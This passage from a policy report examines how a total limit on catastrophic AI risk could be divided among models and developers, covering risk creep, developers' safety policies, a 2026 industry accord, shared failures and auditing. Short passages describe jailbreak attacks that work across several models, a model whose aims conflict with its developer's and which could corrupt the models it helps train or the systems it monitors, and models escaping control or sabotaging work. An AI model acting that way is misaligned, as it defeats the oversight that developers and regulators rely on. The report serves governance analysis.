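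It is also unclear what counts as one model. Epoch's count leaves out the versions that people build on top of an existing model. A later table of test results from Epoch AI has at least five entries for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which differ in how much the model reasons before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the same model does better on many tasks when it has more time to think. Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models together on one task. A 2024 California bill selected models by training computation, so it would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that could beat many larger ones at coding and maths.

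Still, miscounting the models would have a limited effect. With the total limit of 100 in a million, each model's share would be about 3 in a million for 33 models and 1.8 in a million for 55. That difference is small compared with the likely errors in the risk estimates. A regulator could assume a high number of models, much as British aviation regulators assumed a hundred failure conditions.

Equal shares also suit AI badly because models differ so much in what they can do. Suppose nine of the ten models each have a risk of 1 in a million and the most capable has a risk of 30 in a million. The total is 39 in a million, well within the limit, but the most capable model uses three times its share. The regulator would have to stop that model, which may bring the largest benefits, even though the others leave most of their shares unused.

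### A separate limit for each model

A separate limit for each source is the easiest method to introduce, because a regulator can enforce it with one company's data and nobody has to add up the risk from all sources. Developers' capability thresholds already work roughly this way, since each company judges its own models. However, the total permitted risk grows with every release.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed the safety policies of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). It warns of "risk creep", in which risk accumulates through increases that each stay below the threshold for a single model. If each model in the illustration added 3 in a million and the threshold were 5, no model would cross it, but forty of them would add 120 in a million and exceed the total limit.

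Someone could prevent this by recording the increases. If developers measured each new model against a world that already contained all the earlier ones, the increases would add up to the whole rise in risk since the first model. But the companies in the survey measured from different starting points. Anthropic compared a model without safeguards to a fixed baseline from 2023. Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that existing tools, including other companies' models, did not. If two models could help with the same attack, Anthropic's method would count the danger both times, while Meta's would count it only for the first, so adding figures from the two methods would give a number with no clear meaning.

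Several of the policies also let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor had weaker ones. OpenAI could do so if another company had released a similarly capable system without comparable protections, as long as the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had a similar clause, and both companies promised to remain more protective than the competitor. Google said its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

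These clauses are understandable in a competitive market, where one company's restraint may achieve little. But under a limit on total risk, a competitor that releases a dangerous model uses up part of the limit, so everyone else has to be more careful rather than less.

### Who could keep the sum?

A limit on the sum would protect the public however many models there were, but someone must have the authority to say that the total is used up. In September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It has four layers:

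- Each company monitors its own models during training and use.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives the reports.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". None of the accord's four layers involves adding up risk across companies, or refusing a model because other companies have used up the total risk limit. The companies agreed to meet to set standards, which would give them a chance to choose a common scale for risk.

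Lawmakers have also mostly treated each developer's risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues describe European guidance under which a developer must add safeguards, halt a release or recall a model if that model's own risk is unacceptable. The California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to plan against mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage from their own models.

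A national regulator that did add up the risk from AI models would cover only some of those models. Epoch AI's table includes at least 30 models that nine developers released or announced between January and mid-June 2026. Four of those developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, are Chinese, and none of the four signed the accord. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average. If that gap held, an American regulator that refused a model would delay similar capabilities by months unless China also refused such models. MIT's researchers faced the same difficulty with a worldwide fleet of reactors, although a reactor takes more than seven months to build.

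At least seven of the 30 models also have open weights, which anyone can download and run, so their developers can't withdraw them to make room for others under a limit on total risk. Models that run only on a developer's own computers are easier to fit under such a limit than reactors or chemical plants are, because the developer can switch off an old model the same day it releases a new one. The limit therefore need not block a safer new model.

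The regulator would also need risk figures it could add up. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer may express a risk as a score such as "moderate", as a matrix, or as ranges of probability and cost. The regulator could not add one company's "moderate" to another's 2 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum says that estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative and the numerical ones often come from expert judgement.

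Even capability, which is easier to test than risk, is hard to place on a common scale. Epoch's index, which combines many tests, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161, with a plausible range from 158 to 170. That range is slightly wider than the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months earlier. Some of this uncertainty may affect all models alike, so the ranking could be more reliable than the scores, but a ranking can't be compared with a risk limit of 1 in 10,000.

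### A cap for each developer

Capping each source as well as the sum prevents any single source from using up the whole limit and reduces the effect of one bad estimate. If the estimated risks add up to a limit of 100 in a million, and one model at the cap of 20 in a million is really ten times as dangerous as estimated, the true sum is 2.8 times the limit. For AI, however, an error of a hundredfold is easy to imagine, and the true sum would then be about 21 times the limit.

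The cap would also fail if one mistake affected every estimate. Ziosi and colleagues note that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous outside evaluations. If several developers hire the same evaluator and its tests miss a dangerous ability, all their estimates will be too low.

A regulator would probably do better to cap the risk from each developer than from each model. OpenAI has at least seven 2026 models in Epoch's table. If each model were allowed a risk of 20 in a million, five of them could use up the total limit of 100 in a million. A cap on OpenAI as a whole would remove any gain from dividing a system into several models. New South Wales took a similar approach when it made the companies at one chemical complex assess it jointly.

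Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose a numerical risk limit, but several of their arguments support treating the developer as the source. They estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers and expect this group to change much more slowly than the models. As an example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Some risks, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee, also aren't tied to any particular model. Examining a whole developer for such risks is closer to an accounting firm's audit of a bank than to an inspection of one aircraft type, and Ball and Ramakrishnan take financial regulation as one of their precedents.

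A spending threshold would not cover a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Companies could also stay under it by transferring work to affiliates, although Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that regulators could treat closely related companies as one. A cap for each developer still requires someone to track the total across all developers.

### Limits based on the expected number of models

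Setting limits from a forecast would tell developers in advance how strict the rules will become. But forecasts for AI vary widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the research centre GovAI, gives a range of 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. With the illustrative total, the limit for each model would be about 1 in a million if there were 103 models and 1 in 3 million if there were 306. Within a few years, an AI regulator's forecast could turn out as wrong as the one American nuclear regulators made in 1973.

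The regulator would also have to decide whether to count releases or models in use. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Opus 4.7 ten weeks later and Opus 4.8 six weeks after that. If each release gets an allowance of 2.5 in a million, a developer that replaces its model every ten weeks can use 13 in a million a year. If the allowance instead covers a year of use, and each old model is withdrawn when it is replaced, the same developer gets only 2.5 in a million.

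The number of models may be the wrong basis for dividing the risk limit. A model with hundreds of millions of users gives criminals far more opportunities than one with a thousand, just as an aircraft type that flies more hours has more chances to crash. A limit per unit of use might therefore be fairer for misuse. But a model that escaped its developer's control could do great harm before it had any outside users, and a limit per unit of use would not cover that danger.

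A tighter limit would be easier to apply to existing AI models than to existing reactors, because a developer can add a safeguard to a hosted model without rebuilding it. The regulator could therefore start with a looser limit and tighten it as the number of models grew. This would work only if the regulator knew the number was growing and the added safeguards were effective.

### When models fail together

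Many AI models share weaknesses. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. That total doesn't measure how often the same attack worked on several models. If an attack did, someone who discovered it could misuse all of those models in the same week.

As with reactors, the simple sum would then greatly underestimate the risk of very large catastrophes. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how an attack on one widely used model could make many businesses and public services malfunction, even if the model had no special ability to cause a catastrophe.

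Models that are fairly safe alone can also be dangerous in combination. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable autonomous model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Suppose each model alone has a 5 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the combination adds another 20 in a million. The separate estimates add up to 10 in a million, but the total risk is 30 in a million. Unlike most shared causes, this interaction makes the sum understate the chance of even one catastrophe.

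A flaw can spread further if developers use AI to build and supervise other AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a model whose aims conflict with its developer's. If the developer uses it to create new models, update old ones or watch for security breaches, the flaw could affect all of that work. Engineers can inspect an aircraft or a reactor for shared causes of failure, but analysts of AI would have to trace which models helped to train or test others. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list even the ordinary dependencies between AI systems.

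### Finding mistakes in time

A few years of operating a fleet of airliners is enough to confirm that it meets its total limit for system failures. Confirming even the illustrative total of 1 in 10,000 a year for AI with 95 per cent confidence would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Regulators would therefore have to learn from smaller events, and how much they could learn depends on the danger.

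Cyberattacks offer the most evidence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026. This was more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find such flaws on its own. Anthropic's partners were already using the model to find and fix flaws. A change of this size shows up in public data within months, but a count of disclosed flaws is weak evidence of how many flaws criminals have found and kept secret.

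For biological weapons or loss of control, the first clear evidence of the risk could be a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum says the most extreme risks are potentially irreversible and usually come without adequate warning signs. Near misses could still provide earlier evidence if companies had to report them. Existing databases of AI incidents are voluntary and incompatible with one another, according to Ziosi and colleagues, and developers disclose little about how people use their models.

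Estimates can also go out of date before anyone tests them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to treat it as expired when those assumptions no longer hold. A regulator that approved a risk share in January might therefore need to reassess it in February. Aviation regulators also reassess modified aircraft, but manufacturers don't modify them every few weeks.

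Developers can correct a hosted model for all its users at once, as Boeing could with the software on the 737 MAX. This is an advantage when the first accident is small enough to survive. It doesn't help with open-weight models, because people can keep running the old copy.

### Inside one company

A developer can meet the first four conditions much better for its own models than a regulator can for the whole industry. It can list its models, require every team to use the same method and refuse a release. It can also test two of its models together, which neither a regulator nor a competitor could easily do. In this respect it resembles an aircraft manufacturer or reactor designer, who can add up the risks in one assessment.

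Suppose a developer has a risk allowance of 10 in a million a year and caps each kind of hazard at 4. It estimates the risk from biological weapons at 4, from cyberattacks at 3 and from autonomous behaviour at 1, and keeps the remaining 2 for hazards it has overlooked. A new model would add 2 to the risk from cyberattacks. The total would be 10, but cyberattacks would exceed their cap and the reserve would be gone. The developer would have to improve its safeguards, retire an older model or hold back the new one.

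Even this modest use of the method would be a change, since developers' policies rarely explain how to combine risks. The method also requires a complete list of hazards. The policies that the Frontier Model Forum surveyed all covered at least two of the three hazards in the example, but some left one out. A developer that didn't count autonomous behaviour would appear to be further below its total risk limit than it really was.

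The list must include models that only employees use. Developers often run their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets access. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know little about how companies decide to do this, and some researchers suspect that many companies have no internal rules for these decisions. An internal model can still leak dangerous knowledge, sabotage other work or help to train a flawed successor.

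If ten developers each kept their risk within 10 in a million, their combined risk would be within the illustrative total even if nobody calculated it. This would be the same calculation as for equal shares, but with the total divided among developers instead of models. It would leave out dangers that arise only when people combine different companies' models. An eleventh developer with the same share would take the permitted total above the limit unless someone reduced the other shares.

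This arrangement is weak because the company estimates the risk of products it wants to sell. If no outsider sets its allowance, the company can also raise the allowance when a model exceeds it. The accord's board committee could ask for the sum and refuse a release that would exceed the allowance, and the outside auditor could check the estimates, but the accord doesn't require them to.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computers, models and decision-making together. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but they say the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, outsiders would have to take much of a developer's total risk figure on trust.
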